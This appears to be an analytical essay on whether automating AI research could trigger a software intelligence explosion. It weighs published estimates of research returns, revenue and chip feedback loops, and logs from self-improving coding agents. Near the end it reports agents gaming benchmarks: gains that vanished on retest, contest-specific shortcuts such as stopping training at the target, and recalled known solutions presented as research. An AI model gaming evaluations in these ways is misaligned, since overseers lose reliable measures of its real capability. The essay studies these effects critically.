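The number 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix. The two stocks generally don't rise by equal percentages, but a matrix like this one always has some mix of percentage rises for which the additions to each stock go up by the same multiple of that stock's own rise. The dominant eigenvalue is that multiple, and growth is explosive when it exceeds one.

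With two stocks, the test is simpler. If both diagonal entries are below one, growth is explosive exactly when the product of the two cross-effects is greater than the product of the amounts by which the diagonal entries fall short of one. Here the cross-effects give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the shortfalls give 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so growth is explosive. If better software raised chip purchases by 0.3% instead of 0.5%, the cross-effects would give 0.15, and growth would fade. If either cross-effect is zero, the loop is broken, however strong the other is.

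Davidson and colleagues also simulated a whole economy, using trends in AI progress to set the model's parameters. In the simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Automating that 5% alone would presumably have had little effect.

### How strongly must revenue respond?

Cunningham and colleagues break the eigenvalue condition for AI into three contributions, which together have to exceed one. The first is the software loop, the second runs from revenue to training compute and data, and the third runs from revenue to the chips researchers use.

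A simplified case shows how much the money has to add. Let effective compute be chips times efficiency, and suppose that a 1% rise in effective compute raises purchases of new chips by θ% (theta), with θ below one. In the standard model with r below one, software falls short by β − λ and chips by 1 − θ, while the cross-effects are λ and θ. Growth is explosive when

λ × θ > (β − λ) × (1 − θ)

Multiplying this out and dividing by β leaves

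r + θ > 1

The revenue loop therefore only has to make up the software loop's shortfall. If r is 0.7, θ has to exceed 0.3, which means a doubling of effective compute has to raise chip purchases by more than 23%.

On a generous reading of current figures, θ appears to be about 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue and training efficiency each grow about threefold a year. Computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, so effective compute, which combines capacity and efficiency, grows nearly eightfold. Each 1% increase in effective compute therefore accompanies an increase of about 0.5% in revenue. If r were 0.7 and companies spent a constant share of revenue on chips at constant prices, r + θ would be about 1.2, enough for explosive growth once AI systems do all the research.

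I would not put much weight on that 1.2 for a forecast, because θ was calculated as if better AI caused all the revenue growth. Some of the growth came from customers who were slow to adopt existing systems, and that part would have continued for a while even if the models had stopped improving.

Revenue also cannot triple every year for long. If a company's revenue started at $50 billion and tripled every year, it would exceed US GDP in about six years. Well before then, revenue could keep growing only if AI enlarged the economy itself, and there is little sign of that so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by only 0.8% over the next three.

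The software loop also depends on AI systems getting better at AI research, while the revenue loop depends on them getting better at things customers pay for. Cunningham and colleagues warn that systems could become much better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but improve far less at ordinary work. The link from software to revenue would then weaken just as research accelerated, and r would have to exceed one without help from revenue.

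### Spending ahead of revenue

AI companies buy chips before they have earned the revenue to pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues note that the leading developers fund their budgets largely with money from investors who expect future profits. This can make the reinvestment loop stronger than it would be on revenue alone. A jump in capability may add little to this year's sales but a lot to the profits investors expect over the next decade, and a company can immediately spend the money they invest.

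Much of the money comes from larger firms that rent computing power to AI developers or build AI themselves. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are expected to make $725 billion in combined capital expenditures in 2026, up 77% from about $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Not all of that buys AI chips, but the figures are fairly consistent. If spending grows 1.77-fold and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, the money would buy 2.4 times as much computing power as the year before.

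Expectations can also fall. If a new generation of models disappoints, investors may withdraw before revenue drops, and the same feedback then works in reverse, as less money for chips slows progress. Money that investors provide in advance also has to be justified eventually. A one-time rise in optimism funds only a one-time increase in chips. Extra funding makes growth explosive only if further AI progress keeps attracting more money.

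The revenue loop shows no sign yet of accelerating the supply of chips. In an explosive process, the growth rates of both software and chips eventually rise. The growth rate of chip sales has instead fallen since 2023 and then held steady, while AI revenue and investment rose sharply. This doesn't refute the model, which assumes full automation of research. But the case for an explosive revenue loop then rests on how better AI would affect future spending, and we have no record of that.

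### Chips take time to arrive

Extra revenue turns into working chips much more slowly than new software reaches AI researchers. If an order takes two years to become working capacity, a software acceleration will run for its first two years on chips that companies had already ordered.

Tadepalli holds the stock of chips fixed when modelling a software intelligence explosion, because chips are unlikely to join the feedback loop on such short timescales. A delay in building chips doesn't change the condition r + θ > 1, so growth that would have been explosive still accelerates, but the pace of construction limits the acceleration. If r is below one, a fixed delay also rules out a singularity, since software can't reach infinity within any period on a finite stock of chips.

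A single company can get chips much faster by outbidding other users for them. Epoch AI assumes a lag of only about three months between the sale of a chip and its use. It estimates that computing power equivalent to roughly 16 million Nvidia H100 chips was in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of these H100-equivalents. If those three had outbid everyone else for the rest, they could have increased their computing power about fourfold. That equals about 17 months of growth at 2.6-fold a year, but they could do it only once.

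After that, adding computing power requires making more chips, and supply can sometimes respond quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents. But one supplier's best quarter is weak evidence of how long such growth can last. Cunningham and colleagues name electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on computing power. A shortage of any one is enough to hold it back, since chips can't run without electricity, for example.

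When chip supply can't keep up with demand, some of the extra revenue goes to higher prices instead of more chips. Suppose a 10% rise in spending buys only 5% more chips because sellers charge more. This halves θ, from 0.5 to 0.25. With r at 0.7, the sum r + θ falls from 1.2 to 0.95, and growth that would have been explosive fades. With r at 0.8, the sum is 1.05, and growth still barely accelerates.

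## What do estimates of the returns to AI research show?

The examples so far have assumed values for r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Published central estimates for AI and related software run from about 0.8 to 4. Most of their ranges include 1, the value above which software progress on a fixed stock of chips would accelerate by itself.

### Turning two growth rates into r

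Nobody can observe r directly. In the standard model, though, it equals the ratio of two growth rates as long as progress is steady:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

A growing workforce speeds progress up by λ times the workforce's growth rate, and growing difficulty slows it down by β times the growth rate of efficiency. If the pace of progress stays the same, the two effects cancel, so the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the workforce equals λ/β.

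In October 2026, Tadepalli applied this with efficiency growing at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year (2.5-fold annual growth) and research staff at 0.86 (2.4-fold). Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an r of 1.07, which means that doubling research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep the process going.

A small departure from steady progress would change that answer. With β at 0.5 and both growth rates correct, r would be about 1.3 if the pace of progress was rising by 10% a year, and about 0.8 if it was falling by 10% a year. The data are too rough to rule out either. Steady progress is also least plausible in the years the staffing figures cover, because the leading companies began hiring much faster after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and progress takes time to respond to a change in hiring.

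### Estimates since 2024

The best data come from chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers estimate how many rating points each improvement adds. The researchers converted those points into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, a little more than one standard error below 1.

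For other kinds of software, they had only one average rate of progress per field, which they compared with the number of people publishing in that field. The median estimates were 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. With one data point per field, they could not check whether the model fitted the data.

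In their March 2025 report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson started from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They argued that it leaves out both post-training gains, which multiply the gains from better training, and new capabilities that don't show up as efficiency. Including either one might raise r by up to a factor of two, so they settled on a range of 1 to 4. That range applies to research with a growing supply of chips. For a fixed supply, the case that matters for a software intelligence explosion, they lowered it to roughly 0.5 to 2.

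Davidson and Thomas Houlden made more adjustments in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They also started with 1.4, doubled it to 2.8 because better training makes each AI researcher more capable, and raised it to 4 to account for post-training. They then lowered it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because improvements should get harder to find by 2030.

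The final figure is close to the starting one only because large corrections happen to offset each other. The first doubling is a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from toy experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. The final r would have been about 1.0 with the lower factor and 1.5 with the higher one. Davidson and Houlden also used judgement to set their range of 0.4 to 3.6, which extends a factor of three either side of 1.2. From this range, they put the probability that software progress would accelerate after full automation at about 60%.

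Their r is also defined differently, as λ/β multiplied by the importance of labour in research. They put that importance at one half, with experimental compute supplying the rest. Their central values for λ and β give a λ/β of 2.4 before that adjustment.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, used the same method of counting publications and estimated r at 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. When they instead measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power, with about two-thirds of the weight on computing power, effort grew at 1.15 a year and efficiency at about 1.1, so r was just under 1. They reasoned that if labour can only partly replace experiments, a workforce that grows while experimental compute stays fixed would get about a third of these returns. That correction puts all of their estimates below 1 and would reduce Tadepalli's 1.07 to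 about 0.36.

| Source | Field | Main data | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Computer chess | Stockfish tests and rating gains | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | AI software | Earlier estimates, adjusted | none given | 1–4 |
| Forethought, August 2025 | AI software | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | Publications, training efficiency | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
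| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | Publications, training efficiency | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Mainly language models | Running costs, training efficiency, staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The estimates from 2024 and 2025 are out of date because they describe research that people did with little help from AI agents. Tadepalli's is the only estimate from 2026, and half of its evidence on efficiency comes from older records. The six rows are also not independent, because four of them rely at least partly on the same few measurements of progress in computer vision. Their rough agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

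### Where Tadepalli's 1.07 comes from

The efficiency estimate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four measurements that differ widely. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a model, so Tadepalli gives half the weight to the one measurement of that cost.

| Measurement | Growth per year | Weight | r from this measurement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to run open models at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
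| Computing needed to train language models to a fixed level | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train image classifiers to a fixed level | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains in language models that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The last row comes from the retraining experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. Without that row, r would be about 1.25.

Tadepalli's two conditions for a software intelligence explosion are that r is above one and that AI takes over the human-only share of research quickly enough. No public record lists the tasks of AI research and which of them AI can do, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it in 50% of attempts. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software and the rest to more training compute.

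To get from horizons to research, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The remaining question is how much research work consists of long tasks. In the baseline, every doubling of the horizon lets AI take over 60% of the work that only people could do before. The returns on the capability side, which also have to exceed one, are then

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

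1.31 measures how quickly the amount of work falls as task length increases, 1.93 is the yearly growth rate of the horizon, and 0.61 is σ, the degree to which tasks can substitute for one another.

The result is less secure than it looks. The 1.31 comes from just 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had fitted the same data from one hour upwards, the figure would have been 0.52, and doubling the horizon would have automated only 30% of the remaining work. That change alone lowers the capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero instead lowers them to about 1.3, and making both changes lowers them to about 0.5. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much research, so a long horizon on them may exaggerate how much of a researcher's job a model can do.

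### What the 49% means

Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times and counted how often both conditions held. The last column shows how much of the uncertainty about the outcome would disappear if we knew that row's input exactly.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Growth rate of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
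| How quickly work thins out at longer task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Growth rate of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, so growth in the model was explosive in those draws. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. In 7%, efficiency improved fast enough but capability didn't, and in the remaining 7%, neither did.

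The 49% is a share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns that it is not a probability. The evidence is noisy and mostly describes past AI development. A result near one half was almost inevitable because the central estimate was so close to the threshold. Leaving out the lowest of the four efficiency measurements would raise the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition from 56% to just over two-thirds.

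Efficiency was the tighter of the two conditions in 80% of draws. This result is more robust because it doesn't depend on whether either number exceeds one or on the growth of research staff, which divides both numbers and so cancels out.

### How much must a better model help?

Cunningham and colleagues turned the question round in September 2026. They asked how much a better model would have to help researchers for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their condition is

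r × (rise in research productivity per point) × (points per unit of efficiency growth) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues take r to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Past models gained about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and they assume that the same increase in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The productivity term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

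If efficiency triples in a year, the index rises by about seven points. To maintain that pace as research gets harder, those seven points must triple research effort, so each point must raise effort by a little over 15%.

The actual gain per point appears to be below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% a point over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

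Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, the figure would be 4% per point.

But the 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, and Cunningham and colleagues think the current figure is probably rising. The average would be the same if the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points. In that extreme case, the recent figure would be at least 17%, already above the threshold.

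Another check is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. In Cunningham and colleagues' framework, the productivity gain per point equals this share multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach 15%, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI. None has published its share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but without the starting level we can't tell how close it is to half. The multiplier also relies on a study from 2023.

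The threshold depends on growth rates that may be out of date. The table keeps the 6.5 points fixed and varies the two growth rates used to calculate r.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | r | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3-fold | 4-fold | 0.8 | 19% |

Tenfold growth in efficiency is plausible: it is Anson Ho's best guess for all kinds of training, including post-training, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). At that rate, even the average figure of 9% would be above the threshold. Fourfold growth in effort is also plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and each dollar buys more computing power than it did the year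 before. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration is reasonable given their inputs, but it would not hold if one of those inputs were revised upward by a large amount.

### Progress that nobody can measure well

Both calculations depend heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The pretraining estimates that Ho collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error bars. Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used to train a model, and benchmarks stop being useful once most models score near the top, so a trend line is often based on only a few models. Ho's own 80% range for all training is twofold to 50-fold a year. Dividing these growth rates by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth would put r anywhere between 0.8 and 4.5.

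More data of the same kind might not help, because newer models tend to have both better algorithms and more training compute, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. The usual statistical method also assumes that every company has equally good software at any given time. Ho, who used this method in earlier work, acknowledges Whitfill's argument that it could make progress look up to nine times too fast. If so, r for language models would fall far below one.

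Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains depended on growing training runs, which is another reason for doubt. Cunningham and colleagues respond that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because companies were scaling up and wanted such algorithms. Nobody had much reason to look for methods that keep improving small training runs. AI researchers confined to a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look, and we can't tell from past progress what they would find.

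### What counts as research effort?

The ratio's denominator, research input, is no easier to measure. Counts of publications leave out ideas from neighbouring fields. For instance, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to work on computer vision. Counts of company staff leave out academic research and include people who do no research.

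The choice of what to count as research effort can matter more than any refinement of the model. Tadepalli uses staff growth at the leading companies, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year. With that figure, the estimate of r rises from 1.07 to about 4.4. If experimental compute also counts as effort, r drops to 0.8. Counting only the leading companies' staff probably makes r too low, because those companies build on everyone else's published work, but nobody knows how much outside research contributes to the best models.

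Estimates of productivity gains have a different problem, which is that most are self-reported. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain at Anthropic. A randomised experiment would be better, but METR (2026) considers an accurate one very difficult to run. In its own follow-up trial, developers were selective about which tasks they submitted and did not record their time reliably. Benchmarks of AI research are not yet a substitute. Most lack a good human comparison, and an agent that does well on textbook problems may still be unable to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading companies use.

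### From human researchers to AI researchers

Even a perfect estimate of r from past data would describe only human researchers. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard model was designed for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year. Forecasts of an explosion apply it to a workforce that might grow by several orders of magnitude within a few years. A λ estimated from human researchers may not hold for copies of one AI model.

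In an early test of how far extra spending on AI researchers goes, METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than it does with spending on people. The test covered only one task and one generation of agents, but it suggests that a dollar spent on agents and a dollar spent on people should not enter the formula as the same kind of effort.

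It is also unclear how many extra copies of an AI researcher would contribute as much as making it smarter, and Ho and Whitfill know of little data on this. The true r is higher than the estimates suggest if greater intelligence helps research a great deal, and lower if intelligence is harder to improve than efficiency.

### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill concluded in 2025 that theory and historical statistics had yielded most of what they could, and that controlled experiments were now the best way to learn more. They proposed measuring how much software progress comes from better training data, randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers to see how much less they discover with a small one, and testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They didn't expect these experiments to settle the matter, partly because a test at the largest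 scale costs as much as a leading model.

Researchers have since run at least one of these experiments. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), they took a public recipe for building language models and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on every combination of recipe and text. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, much less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would suggest.

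The result doesn't justify dividing this slower growth by Tadepalli's staff growth, which would give an r of about 0.5. The largest training run used 10^19 operations, around a ten-millionth of what a leading model needs, and many inventions of the period help only at larger scale. The experiment also used public recipes and left out post-training and AI-written data.

The finding about data could support either side. Most of the newer collections are better selections from the same scrape of the web, and the gains from filtering a fixed stock of text are limited. But the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that much of this work consists of trying out a data set and checking whether the model improves. Automated researchers could run many such tests quickly.

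The experiment with random computing budgets would give the most direct evidence on whether r stays above one when chips are fixed. In September 2026 it was still on Cunningham and colleagues' list of things they would like AI companies to do. They concede that it would be expensive with human teams and suggest using AI agents instead. An even cheaper option is a survey, in which a company could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

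## Do today's self-improving systems gain less with each round?

Some AI systems that work on AI software log every round, so we can see their gains directly instead of inferring them from estimates of r for a whole field. Within a single run, the gains mostly shrink. But none of the best-documented systems completes the whole improvement cycle, because they change the program around a language model or the recipe for training a small one, while the model making these changes stays the same.

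### A coding agent that rewrites itself

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that edits its own code. The agent consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a program that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. Another model reads the record of a problem the agent failed to solve and proposes one improvement. The agent writes this improvement into its own program, and the new version takes SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems. Any version that can still edit code joins the archive.

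After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems, up from 20%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, so improved agents never helped make further improvements. Its gains tapered off quickly, and it stopped at 39%. This suggests that feedback can offset some of the decline in gains.

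With feedback, the system gained more points overall but fewer per dollar. The self-modifying version gained 30 points in 80 rounds, or 0.38 a round, while the other version gained 19, or 0.24 a round if it also ran for 80. The second run cost only about $10,000, so it gained 1.9 points per thousand dollars, compared with 1.4 for the self-modifying version.

Much of the extra cost probably went on testing. Only agents that can still edit code are tested on more than ten problems, and the self-modifying version produced more of them (51% of new agents, compared with 33%). The strongest agents are then tested on 200 problems, which would cost nearly $1,200 at the quoted price of $350 for 60, so rounds in this design become more expensive as agents improve. The cheaper version might still have been worse value in the long run, because it had nearly stopped improving and spending another $12,000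 on it might not have closed the 11-point gap.

Self-modification also helped only when the system searched widely. When the system always modified its best agent so far, it reached only 39.7%, about the same as without self-modification.

Later systems have mostly changed how they search for improvements. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the successors covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), evaluates an agent by its descendants as well as its own score. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) examines whether agents can choose which changes to keep without running the test, which would remove one of the most resource-intensive parts of each round. It also notes that recent systems of this kind have kept the language model fixed.

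### Smaller steps, faster progress

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used an AI agent to improve the training of a small language model. The agent changes the training code, trains a model for five minutes, keeps the change if the model's error falls, and tries again. According to VentureBeat, it tested about 700 changes in two days and found roughly 20 that also worked on larger models. Together, these changes cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

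Karpathy's project, *nanochat*, keeps a leaderboard of this training time, so we can compare the automated step with the ones that came before it.

| Step | Training time afterwards | Reduction | Days since previous record | Reduction per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, less precise arithmetic | 2.91 hours | 4% | 4 | 1.1% |
| Larger batches of text | 2.76 hours | 5% | 3 | 1.7% |
| New training data | 2.02 hours | 27% | 27 | 1.1% |
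| Automated loop | 1.80 hours | 11% | 2 (length of run) | 5.6% |

The gain per step fell from 27% to 11% when the loop took over, but the gain per day rose about fivefold.

The daily figures are rough. Nobody recorded how many of the 27 days went into finding the new data, and the two-day figure excludes the time Karpathy spent building the loop. The definition of a step is also arbitrary. The same two days of automated work can be counted as one step, as about 20 changes worth around 0.6% each, or as 700 experiments that contributed less than 0.02% each on average.

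The loop also could not have made the biggest improvement in the table because, according to Garry's List, it never modifies the file that prepares the training data. Most of the changes it kept in an earlier run adjusted settings such as learning rates and batch size.

### Agents and people on the same problem

METR's NanoGPT study measures how much each gain costs in dollars. The task comes from a public contest to train this small model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight chips. METR started its agents from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and gave each up to five days and up to $10,000 for its own running costs and its experiments.

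METR reports how much an agent could spend before people with the same budget would have done better, under three assumptions about the price of human progress. Each answer gives a point on the agent's curve. For instance, if people pay $2,500 for each 1% and draw level with the agent at $2,300, the agent must have gained 0.92% by then. For GPT-5.5, the three points are:

| Spent so far | Total gain | Price per further 1% since the previous row |
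|---|---|---|
| $160 | 0.16% | $1,000 |
| $2,300 | 0.92% | about $2,800 |
| $9,400 | 0.94% | over $100,000 |

Claude Opus 4.8 followed a similar path and ended at around 1.5%. METR describes the newer models' gains as roughly log-linear into the thousands of dollars, meaning each doubling of spending adds about the same amount. For GPT-5.5, this pattern held only up to about $2,300.

Human progress on the same problem has not flattened in this way. METR estimates that each 1% gain has cost about $2,500 of human labour since early 2025, while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. The flattening of the agents' curves therefore doesn't show that the problem had run out of improvements. Two leading contributors told METR that ideas were getting scarcer, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate.

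The human figure is a rough estimate based on those two interviews and a language model's guesses at how long each contribution took. It leaves out computing costs, which made up 70 to 90% of what most of the agents spent, and the cost of the research that contributors borrowed. Before 2025, when they mostly adopted known methods, a 1% gain cost only about $200. METR doubts that the price would stay constant over a wider range.

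### Why a flattening curve is weak evidence

A score with a maximum, such as the percentage of SWE-bench problems solved, must eventually flatten, even if the agent's underlying ability keeps growing. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves that the gains on such a score form a convergent series.

The fixed model also limits how far a system can improve, although the system may start well below that limit. *Audit the Scaffold* gives the example of an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation, then reuses it in later rounds to check repairs that it couldn't check before. The agent can then do more with the same model. How far such gains go depends on the model. *Dalek* (2026) recounts that the average performance of STOP, a 2024 program that improves other programs and then itself, rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models.

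In the wider process, companies replace the model. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into their final agent, its score rose from 50% to 59.5% without any further rounds. The same model in the original agent scored only 19%, so the new model and the rewritten program worked far better together than separately. In METR's study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress at any budget, while their successors gained 1 to 1.5%. Each model's curve can flatten while the next model's curve starts higher. That isn't evidence of self-improvement, though, because people did much of the work on the newer models.

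Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, argued in 2026 that this gap is fundamental because repeated changes to the code around a model cannot supply new training data. That is correct for the systems described here. The Darwin Gödel Machine does no training, and Zhang and colleagues left rewriting training scripts to future work.

The argument is weaker for a company that trains its next model on its agents' output. An agent that solves 50% of a set of problems produces more correct solutions than one that solves 20%, and automatic tests can pick them out. Better code around the model would then indirectly supply new training data, at least for work that a computer can check.

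Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that AI systems above human level would have to make their own training data, and that this would slow progress. But it argues that the slowdown would be about the same at every stage, so if each step would otherwise have taken less time than the last, it still would. However, if good data becomes harder to make as systems improve, for example because fewer of their answers can be checked, the steps could get longer.

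AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, comes closer to improving itself, because in 2025 it sped up parts of the training for the models it runs on. Faster training frees computing power for the next model but doesn't supply data either. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) groups AlphaEvolve with Karpathy's loop as a method that improves solutions while the agent stays fixed. METR counts AlphaEvolve's speed-ups as anecdotal evidence, and a few separate speed-ups can't show whether gains grow or shrink with each round.

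The effort behind each round can also change. *Rehearse* (2026) examines public logs of AutoSOTA, in which agents try to improve machine-learning code from published papers. In the first two rounds, 70% of the changes helped, but only 43% did from the sixth round on. An agent therefore needed about 1.4 attempts per useful change early on and 2.3 later. If later attempts took 39% less time, useful changes would arrive as often as before.

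Some of that decline may also be avoidable. Agents got better final results from the same number of training runs when they proposed several ideas, compared them with similar past attempts and ran only the most promising. Later rounds therefore gain little partly because of how agents choose experiments, and a better agent might choose differently.

### Why a rising curve is weak evidence too

Progress charts usually plot the best score so far, which can't fall. Such a chart would hide the score drops at rounds 4 and 56 among the direct ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. The best score can also rise by luck when a system tries hundreds of variants on a noisy test. The recorded scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 improved during METR's runs, but the improvement vanished when METR retested their solutions.

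Even gains that hold up in a second test may be less useful than they seem. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the remaining gain came from stopping training as soon as the error reached the target, which helps in the contest but would not help anyone train a better model.

Agents can also make steep early gains by remembering improvements that people have already found. METR discarded a set of runs that started from a November 2024 record because the agents appeared to know what people had done next. Those runs measured recall at least as much as research. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, said it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and then did so.

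A system can also raise its score by using more computing power on each problem. One change the Darwin Gödel Machine made to itself was to attempt a problem several times and have a model pick the best answer, which anyone could do without self-modification. *Dalek* cites a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues that compared automatically rewriting the code around a model with using more computing power on each answer. With the same budget, rewriting the code did not consistently do better, and its gains carried over only weakly to new problems.

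Zhang and colleagues' own transfer tests give mixed evidence on this point. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, self-modification raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7% with the model used during the run, OpenAI's o3-mini. With two Claude models, the same rewritten agent beat the original by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. These small gains suggest that most of the changes made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share, although Zhang and colleagues take them as a sign that the improvements generalise.

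The size of a gain depends on the starting point as well as the system. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), the same kind of loop improved three training recipes by 0.81%, 4.59% and 38.7%. The largest gain was almost 50 times the smallest, probably in part because some recipes had far more room for improvement.

Finally, continued improvement may depend on ideas from people. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran about 10,000 automated experiments on a version of the NanoGPT contest in which the model and data were fixed. Its agents were very good at tuning settings and combining existing methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed new records set by people to keep improving.

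## How fast and how far could growth go before it slowed?

No real process reaches infinity, even when the equations describing it do. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below one, because AI progress will run into computational and physical limits. The value of r alone doesn't determine how much progress an explosion would produce, how quickly, or where it would stop. Growth that slows from the start can still bring years of progress within months, while accelerating growth can hit a limit early.

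### Fast progress that fades

Suppose a company has been tripling its algorithmic efficiency every year, and then hands all its research to AI systems that do a hundred times as much work as its staff did. With λ at 0.5, progress becomes ten times as fast. Suppose also that r is 0.7, so progress slows from then on.

Since r is λ/β, β is 0.5/0.7, or 0.714. On a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), which is A^(−0.214), so each doubling of efficiency cuts the pace by about 14%. After t years, the pace as a multiple of the old one is

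pace = 10 ÷ (1 + 2.35t)

The 2.35 is 0.214 times the initial growth rate, which is 10 × ln 3, or about 11 a year.

| Time since automation | Pace compared with before | Progress so far, in years at the old pace | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 0 | 1 |
| 6 months | 4.6 times | 3.3 | 38 times |
| 1 year | 3.0 times | 5.1 | 280 times |
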